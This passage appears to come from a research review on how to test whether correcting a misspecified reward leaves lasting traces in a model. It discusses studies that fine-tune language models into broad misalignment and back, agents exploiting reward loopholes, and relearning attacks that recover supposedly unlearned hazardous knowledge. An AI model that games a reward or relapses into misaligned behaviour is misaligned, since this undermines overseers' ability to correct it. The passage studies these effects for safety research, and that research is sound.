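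A separate question is whether late exposure does any harm, and answering it requires a control that was never exposed to the wrong reward. Suppose the never-misspecified run scores 0.78 after 60 million steps and 0.79 after 80 million. The swapped run, with 80 million correct steps, is 0.03 below the 80-million-step control score, and the corrected run is 0.06 below the 60-million-step score. Both runs had 60 million steps to recover. About half of the corrected run's shortfall would then be harm that the wrong reward does whether it comes early or late, and the other half would be due to the wrong reward coming first. This split is approximate because a given gain in score is usually harder to achieve near the ceiling.

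Longer final phases make the budgeting problem less serious, because extra practice should hardly matter once all the curves are flat. In the example, the never-misspecified run gains only 0.01 between 60 and 80 million steps, so 20 million steps of practice are unlikely to explain a difference of 0.04.

As with the corrected run, the experimenter has to check that the swapped run learned the wrong behaviour, because an agent that already performs well may never discover a loophole. If the swapped run kept behaving correctly through 40 million steps on the wrong reward, its good final score would show that early correct training protected it from learning the exploit, not that learning the exploit late is harmless.

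### Carry-over and washout

Medical researchers have a similar problem in crossover trials, in which each patient gets two treatments in sequence. In the simplest design, some patients get treatment A and then B, and the others get B and then A. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines a carry-over effect as an effect of the first treatment that persists into the second period. A washout is an interval without treatment that allows the first treatment's effect to wear off.

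Carry-over is a nuisance in a medical trial, and Dwan and colleagues recommend the design for stable conditions and for treatments with reversible, short-lived effects. In a correction experiment, the researcher wants to measure carry-over. The difference between the corrected and from-scratch runs, A − B, is the carry-over from the wrong reward, and C − B is the carry-over from earlier correct training.

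A trial with only the sequences AB and BA cannot distinguish carry-over from a treatment that works differently in the second period. The two-phase swap has the same weakness. Correct training might be less effective in the second phase because the wrong reward left damage, or because it is less effective on any network that has already had a lot of training. The never-misspecified run helps separate these explanations because it shows what correct training does after earlier correct training.

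Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, call a design strongly balanced if each treatment immediately precedes every treatment, including itself, equally often. Their model estimates a separate carry-over effect for each treatment only when the design has this property. A machine learning experiment can easily meet this requirement. It can also start every sequence from an exact copy of the same network, whereas a clinical trial cannot start with identical patients.

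A patient's body clears a drug while the patient waits, but a network's weights stay the same until training changes them, so the final correct phase has to serve as the washout. Some drug trials also use the second treatment period as the washout. Dwan and colleagues quote one in which the investigators omitted the drug-free interval for safety, believing that eight weeks on the second treatment would be long enough for the first to wear off before the final measurements.

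*Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* describes a related method, analytic washout, which ignores the measurements taken just after each switch. According to the paper, this requires untestable assumptions about how long carry-over lasts. For a network, though, the experimenter can partly test them by extending the final phase and checking whether the gap keeps shrinking.

Carry-over can also be one-sided. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a drug that may make a later placebo appear effective, whereas the placebo is unlikely to affect a later drug. Both phases of training change the weights, so neither is equivalent to a placebo. A good first phase might protect the network from the bad one, so a difference between the two orders could reflect protection as well as damage.

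An N-of-1 trial goes further and switches a single patient back and forth several times. Researchers recommend this design for treatments that act quickly, wash out quickly and have no carry-over, according to *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026). Two experiments on language models in 2026 used the same kind of alternation to test for carry-over.

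### Cycles of risky and safe advice

*An Emergent Mirage* tested whether a model's history of good and bad fine-tuning affects how it responds to more of either. The experimenters used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. In one sequence, they trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again; in the other, the order was safe, risky, safe. Each phase lasted about 700 steps.

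Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model. The experimenters tried a minimal adapter and a larger one that affected more of the model. During training they repeatedly tested the model by asking it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a second model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

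Training on risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, and as few as 40 safe examples then greatly reduced the misalignment. When the model trained on risky advice again, it stayed aligned. These results initially suggested that training history mattered a great deal, and that recovery was almost immediate and protected the model from becoming misaligned again.

The experimenters then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They produced new safe answers of about the same length as the risky ones and repeated the cycle. This time the second round of risky advice did misalign the model, and realignment was much slower than it had first appeared. They report similar trends with medical advice.

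The study does not explain why length had this effect. One possibility is that longer answers contain more text to learn from, so the safe phase provided more training even though the number of examples was the same. As with the unequal epochs in the warm-start experiments, it would be sensible to match the amount of training, here in words as well as steps. Otherwise the number of steps needed to recover may depend more on the format of the corrective data than on the condition of the model.

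The two sequences cannot serve as order-swapped controls for each other at their endpoints, because the first ends on risky data and the second on safe data. A suitable comparison is between the first sequence after two phases and the second after all three. At those points, both have just had risky and then safe training, and they differ only in the second sequence's additional safe phase at the start. The third phase of the first sequence could also show whether bad behaviour returns faster on re-exposure to risky data.

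Even so, the behavioural test might be too coarse to detect a small amount of leftover misalignment. If none of 400 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the answers come from only eight questions. Those questions also lacked the kind of cue that revealed leftover misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

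The experimenters also looked for traces in the adapter's weights. At each point in training, they subtracted the current weights from the weights five steps earlier and from the weights five steps later, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two differences. This is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have completely reversed direction. Earlier research had linked a sharp turn in the weights to the onset of misalignment. Here, a turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases.

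The fluctuations became larger from phase to phase, which could be an effect of the model's earlier training. But they continued whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so they are poor evidence of lasting damage.

*An Emergent Mirage* argues that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, though it does not dispute that the phenomenon exists. The objection is serious because the artefact affected the two findings that mattered most here, fast recovery and resistance afterwards. The paper's evidence comes from one model and mostly one dataset, apparently without repeated seeds. The length-matched result suggests that the model could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour, but it does not rule out a modest effect of order.

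### Five rounds of misaligning and realigning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that repeated cycles changed how a model responded. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five rounds, each time on unsafe answers and then on safe ones. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), uses pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and make the rejected one less likely.

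For the unsafe phases, they built MisQA, a dataset of 390 harmful questions in 13 categories. Each question has an unsafe answer and a refusal, with the unsafe answer marked as preferred. For the safe phases, they tried two public collections of safety data, and also MisQA with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This last option closely resembles correcting a reward, because the questions and answers stay the same and only the preference changes.

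They measured unsafety as the fraction of 1,900 harmful test questions that the model answered unsafely, as judged by a majority of three other models. The original Llama model scored 0.35. They also tracked average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The reversed MisQA data were the most effective at making the model safe again, but the process was not reversible. Over successive rounds, unsafe training produced lower unsafety scores than before, and safe training produced higher ones, until both levelled off. One of the public datasets gave the same pattern. The other reduced unsafety only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and in later rounds the score stayed near 0.77 whichever kind of training came last. General ability declined modestly over the five rounds.

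Incomplete training in each phase might seem to explain why the scores converged, but a simple calculation counts against it. Suppose unsafe training always moves the score a fraction a of the way towards some upper limit, and safe training always moves it a fraction b of the way towards a lower one. Let m_k and r_k be the scores after the unsafe and safe phases of round k. Then

m_{k+1} − m_k = (1 − a)(r_k − r_{k−1})

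r_{k+1} − r_k = (1 − b)(m_{k+1} − m_k).

If a and b are between 0 and 1, all these changes have the same sign, so the two series must rise together or fall together. But Zhang and colleagues saw them move towards each other. Under this model, the training must therefore have become less effective with each round.

This could be a loss of plasticity, or the model may have memorised both answers to each MisQA question. Zhang and colleagues trained for five epochs in every phase, so when both the good and the bad training used MisQA, the model saw each question 50 times over the ten phases. Switching between the two answers might then require only a small change to the weights, with little effect on how the model answers new questions.

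After each phase, Zhang and colleagues merged the trained adapter into the model and started a new one, so every earlier change remained in the weights. Merging alone does not make the process irreversible, because a new adapter of the same size and in the same place could cancel the old one exactly. However, training did not produce such an adapter.

The experiment has no run that separates the effect of the unsafe phases from that of repeated fine-tuning. A suitable control would train the original Llama only on the safe data for all ten phases. If its general ability declined by the same amount, the unsafe data would not be the cause. The control would also show how the safe data affect an undamaged model, which can't be assumed to become safer. Most attempts to misalign Gemma 2 failed, yet "realigning" it with three of the methods made it less safe. Llama's poor result of 0.63 might also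 be partly due to the safe data.

Every sequence also began with unsafe training, so the experiment cannot show whether early exposure was especially harmful. Its most useful finding for reward correction is that the effects of repeated switching can accumulate. Berariu and colleagues also found cumulative effects in image classifiers when they added data in several stages.

### Two routes to the same training setting

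Path dependence means that the final result depends on the route taken as well as on the final training conditions. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested for it by changing one setting of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like ORPO, DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it compares the model with a fixed reference model, usually its own starting state. For each pair, it minimises

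−log σ(βΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Δ measures how much the model has shifted towards the preferred answer relative to the reference:

Δ = log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)].

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference give to an answer, y_c is the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the method from a goal with two parts, which are to earn a high reward and to stay close to the reference. The setting β is the weight on staying close. The best policy under this goal is

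π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. A larger β therefore means a smaller departure from the reference. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 90 per cent of the time. In DPO's model of preferences, the rewards then differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the ideal Δ is 2.2/β. That is 220 for β = 0.01 and 110 for β = 0.02.

Pollanen trained Mistral-7B along two paths that ended at the same setting, with five seeds per path. Path A had 200 steps at β = 0.01. Path B had 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01. Pollanen measured the margin, which is the length-adjusted log-probability of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. A positive margin means the right answer scores higher.

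| Ability | Path A | Path B | p (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Path B did worse on all three, and Pollanen concludes that training at the higher β caused losses that persisted after β came down. He calls this hysteresis and compares it to metal hardening when it is bent.

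The statistical evidence is suggestive but weak. The published effect size implies a 95 per cent interval for the logic difference of roughly 0.06 to 0.76. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.0625. That is the smallest value possible with five pairs, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction for testing three abilities, the threshold for each would be 0.017, which none of the t-tests meets.

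The logic score is also an average over only three questions. In a separate run at β = 0.01, their margins were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. A change of about 1.2 in any one margin would produce the whole difference between the paths.

The more important problem is that Path B had twice as many training steps as Path A, which resembles a from-scratch run because it matches Path B in the final phase. The study reports no run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, which would be the counterpart of the never-misspecified run. The drop in logic could therefore be the effect of longer training alone, like the eventual decline in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' glucose simulation.

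A result from the same paper makes this explanation more plausible. The main comparison of β values used one seed and 200 steps for each value. The logic margin was −0.02 at β = 0.02 and +0.04 at β = 0.01, so the model at the higher setting was hardly worse after 200 steps. If this holds for the other seeds, most of the loss along Path B appeared during the second phase, at the setting that was supposed to be better.

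There is also some doubt about which phase put more pressure on the model. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences, but in the original derivation a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) both follow the derivation. Pollanen's reading has some basis early in training, when Δ is near zero and the gradient is proportional to β. But he used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales its updates and so cancels most of the effect of a constant factor in the gradient. On the usual reading, Path B began with the tighter restriction and then loosened it, which would let the model drift further from its starting point in the second phase.

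Extending Path A to 400 steps would test this with little compute. If its logic margin also fell to about −0.12, the length of training would explain the result. If the margin stayed near +0.29, the phase at β = 0.02 would be the likely cause. An order-swapped run could then train for 200 steps at β = 0.01, 200 at 0.02 and 200 more at 0.01, to test whether the higher setting does as much harm when it comes later.

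Even if confirmed, the result would be about a training setting, not a wrong reward, because the preferred answers were the same in both phases. To study a corrected reward with DPO, an experimenter could swap the preferred and rejected answers in the first phase, as Zhang and colleagues did with MisQA, then restore them in the second, keeping β constant throughout.

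## Relearning tests for unlearned models

A corrected model can pass every behavioural test its developers think of and still keep traces of its earlier training in its weights. Machine unlearning researchers have the same problem. They try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data, a copyrighted book or dangerous technical information, and need to know whether the knowledge is gone or has only stopped appearing in the model's answers. One way to find out is to train the model a little more and measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

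### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the rest of the training data, on which the model should go on performing well. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal as

U(M, D_f) ≈ A(D_r),

where M is the original model, U is the unlearning procedure, A is the training algorithm, and D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets. The model on the right is the retrained reference, trained from the beginning without the forget set. It does the job that the controls do in the three-run design.

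The reference model may still get some of the forget set right. For example, a classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of an aeroplane will usually still recognise the aeroplane. Successful unlearning should therefore bring accuracy on the forget set down to the reference model's level, which may be well above zero.

Retraining for every deletion request is expensive, so most methods adjust the weights of the existing model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by increasing the loss on the forget set, and developers often combine it with normal training on the retain set to limit harm to the model's other abilities. Other methods train on wrong answers. Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activations when it processes text like that in the forget set. Any of these methods can lower accuracy on the forget set without removing the knowledge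 if it only stops the model from using that knowledge to answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the other answer been true. In symbols,

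I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Checking this directly would take many models trained on different versions of the facts, so researchers usually look for indirect evidence.

### Relearn time and the Anamnesis Index

Relearn time is the number of training steps an unlearned model needs to regain a given accuracy on the forget set. The Anamnesis Index, named after the Greek word for recollection, compares this number with the reference's:

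index = r_unlearned / r_retrained

Here r is the number of training steps until a model's accuracy on the forget set comes within a margin α of the original model's. Suppose the original accuracy was 0.90 and α is 0.05, so the unlearned model and the reference each train on the forget set until they reach 0.85. If the unlearned model takes 30 steps and the reference takes 600, the index is 30/600 = 0.05. The index equals one minus the savings if the reference serves as the from-scratch run.

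An index well below 1 suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. The unlearned model and the reference model train on the same data, and the reference shows how long a network takes to learn that data for the first time. If the unlearned model learns it 20 times faster, its weights probably already contained most of the necessary information.

Removal should produce an index near 1, but so could two effects that cancel out. For example, hidden knowledge might halve the amount the model has to learn, while damage from the unlearning procedure halves the speed at which it learns.

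An index above 1 means that the unlearned model is slower to learn the data than a model that never saw it. Complete forgetting would only make the two equally fast, so something else must be slowing the unlearned model down. The unlearning procedure may have damaged the network or trained in wrong answers that relearning must first undo, and some methods deliberately make further training difficult. The knowledge could still be in the model in any of these cases.

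Like savings, the index depends on the chosen threshold and is undefined if the reference already meets it before relearning.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time means little without a baseline. If an unlearned language model regains its accuracy on the facts after 50 steps, whether that is fast depends on how long a model that never knew them would take to learn them. Measuring this would require finding every text that states the facts and repeating pretraining without those texts. Xu and colleagues describe retraining a language model as prohibitively costly, and most studies use cheaper substitutes.

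Deeb and Roger instead divide the facts to be unlearned at random into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing the facts in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. They make the model unlearn both sets, then train it on T and test it on V. A model that does well must have got the answers from its weights, because the new training didn't contain them. The method relies on unlearning having suppressed both sets in a similar way, so that training on T also undoes the suppression of V.

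The experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions. Three sets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam subjects and hazardous topics. The fourth covered invented birthdays, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. Each test used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The unlearning data were in plain text, while the relearning and test questions were multiple-choice, because a model that has really lost a fact should not be able to give it in another format.

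Their measure is the recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T / accuracy of the original model on V after training on T

Giving the original model the same training controls for the benefit of practice with multiple-choice questions. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and training on incorrect answers). These results used settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on V remained recoverable even when stronger unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25 per cent.

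Guessing makes the recovery rate look somewhat higher than it should. With four options, random guessing is right about 25 per cent of the time. If the original model scores 68 per cent, complete removal of the knowledge would still give a recovery rate of 37 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 60 per cent. That is 81 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

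The result differed for the birthdays, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. Because the birthdays were invented, Deeb and Roger could use a model that had never seen them as a baseline, without repeating any pretraining. After training on T, this model reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy on V. If the original model answered nearly every birthday question correctly, a recovery rate below 35 per cent is close to what complete removal would produce.

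The baseline's score was above 25 per cent probably in part because it was the best of several attempts, but Deeb and Roger selected the unlearned models' scores in a similar way.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. Only one dataset supports this, but it is a reason to be cautious about unlearning tests that use facts added by fine-tuning.

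Deeb and Roger also tested their method on knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 per cent. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and training on T raised it to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect at least this kind of hiding.

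A failure to recover the facts would be weaker evidence, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not help the model recover V. The approach is also unsuitable for general skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into two parts so that learning one does not improve the other.

### What later methods achieve

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same test on Llama 3.1 8B and got much closer to removal. The table shows accuracy in per cent on questions from V, first after unlearning and then after training on T. The last column gives results for three newer techniques combined, including their own, minor component unlearning (MCU).

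| Questions | Original model | RMU | Combination with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous topics, computer security | 57.6 | 28.7, then 54.6 | 25.9, then 31.6 |
| Hazardous topics, biology | 64.0 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 22.8, then 26.4 |
| Years of historical events | 68.4 | 33.0, then 64.3 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

With the combination, accuracy stayed within seven points of guessing even after relearning. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 1.3 points from 65.1, so general damage is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

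Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness of older methods to the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation. Older methods mainly shift the activations along those strong directions, and relearning easily shifts them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that relearning reverses after t steps is

1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90 per cent of a change along a strong direction, it has reversed only 2.3 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore removes the strong directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the weak ones.

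On its own, this formula predicts that relearning would eventually reverse the change along the weak direction too, but would need 100 times as many steps to reverse 90 per cent of it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that training signals along the weak directions largely cancel out across examples, so even unlimited relearning could not reliably restore them. Their main experiments cannot settle this, because they use a limited relearning budget and have no retrained model as a reference.

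They also report the relearning gap, which is accuracy after relearning minus accuracy before it. This measure can exaggerate differences between methods. On the computer security questions, the same combination without MCU rose from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent, a gap of 17.0 points. About five of those points only brought accuracy back to the level of guessing. Adding MCU reduced the gap by 11.3 points, but only 5.6 of those came from lower accuracy after relearning. The other half came from a higher starting accuracy.

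### Image classifiers with a retrained reference

Small image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can train a reference model that never sees the forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They applied a range of unlearning methods to the original classifier and trained the reference without those pictures, starting from the same initial weights as the original. Then they trained all the models for another 10 epochs on the retain set (the remaining training pictures), sometimes adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, and measured accuracy on the other forgotten pictures.

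The reference model recognised just under half of the forgotten pictures. Further training on the retain set alone hardly changed this share, and adding some of the forgotten pictures to the training raised it only slightly. Several unlearned models also started at about 50 per cent, so by that measure the unlearning had worked. But after the same training on the retain set alone, their accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent.

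This is very strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden. The relearning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the models could not have learned them again, and the reference shows that the retain set does not teach a network to recognise them. The models also began at about the same accuracy, which makes the comparison easy to interpret.

The test can show whether the memory remained only if it uses pictures that a network has to memorise. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes as the forget set, the reference recognised almost all of them before any relearning, so the test could not show a difference between it and the unlearned models. They found the same contrast when they chose unusual pictures from all ten classes.

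The methods that best resisted relearning moved the weights furthest from their original values. One added random noise to every weight, much as shrink and perturb does, and then trained on the retain set. But the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

### When the reference relearns too

The reference does not always stay put. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, removed whole classes from image classifiers, then retrained only the last layer, using synthetic feature vectors instead of images. They combined the results in a relearning score:

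RS = 2R_f R_r / (R_f + R_r)

R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is one minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes. If accuracy on the forgotten class rises from 0 to 0.50 and accuracy on the others drops by 0.04, the score is 0.66. Including R_r prevents a model from getting a high score by assigning every image to the forgotten class.

Before relearning, the reference model never identified the missing class. Afterwards, its accuracy on that class was between 12 and 54 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on the class, and between 26 and 80 per cent on CIFAR-100. It had never trained on an image of the class, but features learned from other classes were enough to separate many of its images. A recovery of 50 per cent in an unlearned model could therefore reflect generally useful features rather than hidden knowledge of the class.

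Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's score from the unlearned model's score for the same class to get an excess score. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, along with results from a second test that repairs the last layer using five real images of the forgotten class. It gives the lowest and highest accuracies across the ten classes and the largest excess score for any class.

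| Model | Accuracy after synthetic test | Largest excess score | Accuracy after five-image test | Largest excess score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 12.2–54.1% | – | 2.9–17.8% | – |
| Bad Teacher | 76.9–99.8% | +0.77 | 3.5–95.8% | +0.92 |
| SCRUB | 20.5–47.1% | +0.12 | 0.0–6.6% | −0.06 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 11.0–32.6% | +0.11 | 0.2–5.0% | −0.03 |

Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate a poor model on the forget set, left a lot of recoverable structure. SCRUB and Negative Gradient+ instead push the model away from its old answers. In the five-image test, even their largest excess scores were negative, so for every class these models recovered less than a network that had never seen that class.

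This could be because unlearning actively disrupted their features, rather than because they had forgotten the classes more thoroughly than the reference. A plot of one class after Negative Gradient+ shows its images scattered among the other classes, whereas ordinary training on other classes may leave a new class's images grouped fairly well. The disruption could therefore make a class harder to learn than if the network had never encountered it, which would also produce an Anamnesis Index above 1.

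The conclusion also depends on which test is used. With synthetic vectors, SCRUB and Negative Gradient+ both recovered more than the reference on at least one class, which the five-image test alone would not have shown.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Relearning may fail because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer works. To separate these cases, Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if relearning restores accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. The ideal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, which permanently removes the chosen knowledge and leaves the rest intact.

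The language model tested, Yi-6B, originally had an accuracy of 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. The table gives results for three training setups, with forget-set accuracy before the slash and retain-set accuracy after it.

| Unlearning procedure | After unlearning | Relearning data | After relearning | Type of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, low learning rate | 9.1% / 6.2% | Forget set | 80.0% / 65.0% | Reversible, catastrophic |
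| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, high learning rate | 0.0% / 0.0% | Forget set | 2.1% / 1.8% | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| Selective weight updates, 50 requests | 27.8% / 51.4% | Unrelated text | 31.5% / 53.5% | Seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic |

The first two models performed almost equally badly after unlearning, but after brief training on the forget set, one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. The recovered model's improvement on the forget set is ambiguous, since a retrained reference might also have learned that data from the same training. Its improvement on the retain set is more informative, because brief training on the forget set is unlikely to have taught it everything else it had lost, so most of that knowledge must still have been in its weights.

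The second model's failure to relearn is a sign of a broken network, because its accuracy on the retain set did not recover either. The result would look like perfect unlearning to an experimenter who checked only the forget set.

The two models differed internally before relearning began. For each layer, Xu and colleagues measured how far the activations had moved from the original model's along its two main directions of variation, then averaged the result over the layers. Across four seeds, the average was 11.5 for the low learning rate and 133 for the high one. Relearning reduced these figures to 1.4 and 105. A large shift therefore predicted poor recovery, at least with gradient ascent and the same relearning budget.

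The last row is weaker evidence of permanent removal than its label suggests. The relearning data were unrelated to the forget set, whereas in the main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a substantial loss for forgetting described as non-catastrophic. Xu and colleagues call this case only seemingly irreversible.

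Their definition compares the relearned model with the original, not with a retrained reference, so it can show whether performance returns, but not always whether it returned because the knowledge had been hidden.

### The whole relearning curve and the starting accuracy

Relearn time uses only the moment at which a model crosses a threshold. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the whole curve instead. Their relearning convergence delay adds up the excess error over K steps of relearning:

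delay = Σ (error at step t − best achievable error), for t = 0 to K.

A model that relearns quickly gets a low total because its excess error soon becomes small. The measure needs no accuracy threshold, but it combines how badly the model starts with how slowly it learns. If the excess error begins at e₀ and shrinks exponentially with a time constant of τ steps, the total over a long run is approximately e₀τ. A model that starts with an excess error of 0.8 and has a time constant of 50 steps gets a total of 40. A model that starts at 0.4 with a time constant of 100 steps gets the same total, although it learns half as fast.

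Matching the starting accuracy prevents a lower starting score from counting as deeper forgetting, though it does not make the two networks identical. The experimenter can stop unlearning when the model reaches the reference's accuracy on the forget set, or start measuring each model's relearning once it reaches a common accuracy. In the example, the first model would have a remaining delay of 20 from the point where its excess error has fallen to 0.4, compared with 40 for the second, which shows the difference in learning speed.

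Tran and Woo aim to make the delay as long as possible, and their definition does not include a retrained reference. A longer delay does not always mean better unlearning, because damaged networks also learn slowly. In one of their tests, a classifier had to forget a random 30 per cent of its training images. SalUn, an existing unlearning method, produced a long delay, but the classifier's accuracy on the retain set was 57 per cent, against 93 per cent for the reference.

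The training algorithm used for relearning can also change the result. Tran and Woo's techniques generally gave long delays in classifiers relearning by gradient descent, but adding them to SalUn shortened the delay from 530 to 507 in an image generator relearning with Adam. The step size mattered less. Changing it by a factor of 100 largely preserved the ranking of the methods, although very small steps made some of them hard to tell apart.

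### The choice of relearning data

Xu and colleagues report that relearning on the forget set itself restores performance fastest, while retain-set data and unrelated text work more slowly. Whether the model has already trained on the data can matter even when the data are of the same kind. Siddiqui and colleagues found that hidden knowledge returned less strongly when they replaced the retain set with test images the classifier had never trained on.

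*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on the same topic as the forgotten material lost most of its advantage in bringing that material back when every relearning set got the same number of training steps and the best score within that budget was used. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had appeared to show that related text was the most effective. But BLUR trained for one pass through each set, and the sets differed in size, so some models got more steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during relearning, so the result depended on when it was measured.

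They then compared how topic and sentence form affect relearning, using a language model trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They made the model forget ten of these authors, then asked it for those authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. Another contained questions about different authors' names, worded like the test questions.

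Training on similarly worded questions consistently restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a small amount of training on similarly worded questions restored some names, while further training on the same authors restored none, even though those questions included the names. The similarly worded questions did not include them, so the names that returned must still have been in the model's weights.

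A single relearning set can miss knowledge that another would reveal. Trying several sets reduces this risk, as long as every model, including the reference, is trained on the same data for the same number of steps.

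## Applying relearning tests to a corrected policy

An unlearning test tracks only the return of knowledge that the developer tried to remove. After a reward is corrected, the intended behaviour should come back and the misspecified behaviour should not, so relearning tests can track the return of either one.

The recovery test trains the policy on the correct reward and measures how quickly the intended behaviour returns. If it returns quickly, the wrong reward probably suppressed the policy's competence without destroying it. The relapse test exposes a corrected policy to the wrong reward again and measures how quickly the wrong behaviour returns. If it returns quickly, the correction was probably shallow, meaning it changed what the policy does but left the old behaviour easy to reactivate.

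The recovery test takes place during the correction. The relapse test needs an extra training phase, which the experimenter should run on copies of the finished models because it may ruin them.

### A control for each direction

The from-scratch run is the control for recovery because it shows how long training on the correct reward takes to produce the intended behaviour without the misspecified phase. The never-misspecified run is unsuitable because it has already trained on the correct reward for N_m steps when the corrected run begins its recovery.

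When training starts from a pretrained language model, the from-scratch run also begins with some competence. A corrected model that recovers as fast as the from-scratch run learns has therefore probably lost little, while slower recovery suggests damage.

The control for relapse is the never-misspecified run. When re-exposure begins, it has had as much total training as the corrected run but has never had the wrong reward. The from-scratch run would have had N_m fewer training steps, and networks with less training often learn new things more easily. However, the never-misspecified run has had more training on the correct reward than the corrected run, which might make it more resistant to the wrong one. Testing the from-scratch run as well would show whether this extra training matters.

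Without a control, a fast relapse is weak evidence about a model's history. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model revert to the tendencies of its base model, which had no safety training. The base and misaligned models assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the safety-trained model assigned it a low one. If the paper's argument is right, a model that was never misaligned might also pick up the behaviour within a few training steps.

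The two tests can give any combination of results:

| | Relapses faster than the never-misspecified run | Relapses no faster than the never-misspecified run |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers at least as fast as the from-scratch run | Both behaviours are still available, and training mainly changes which one the policy uses | Competence survived the wrong reward, and the correction left little trace of the wrong behaviour |
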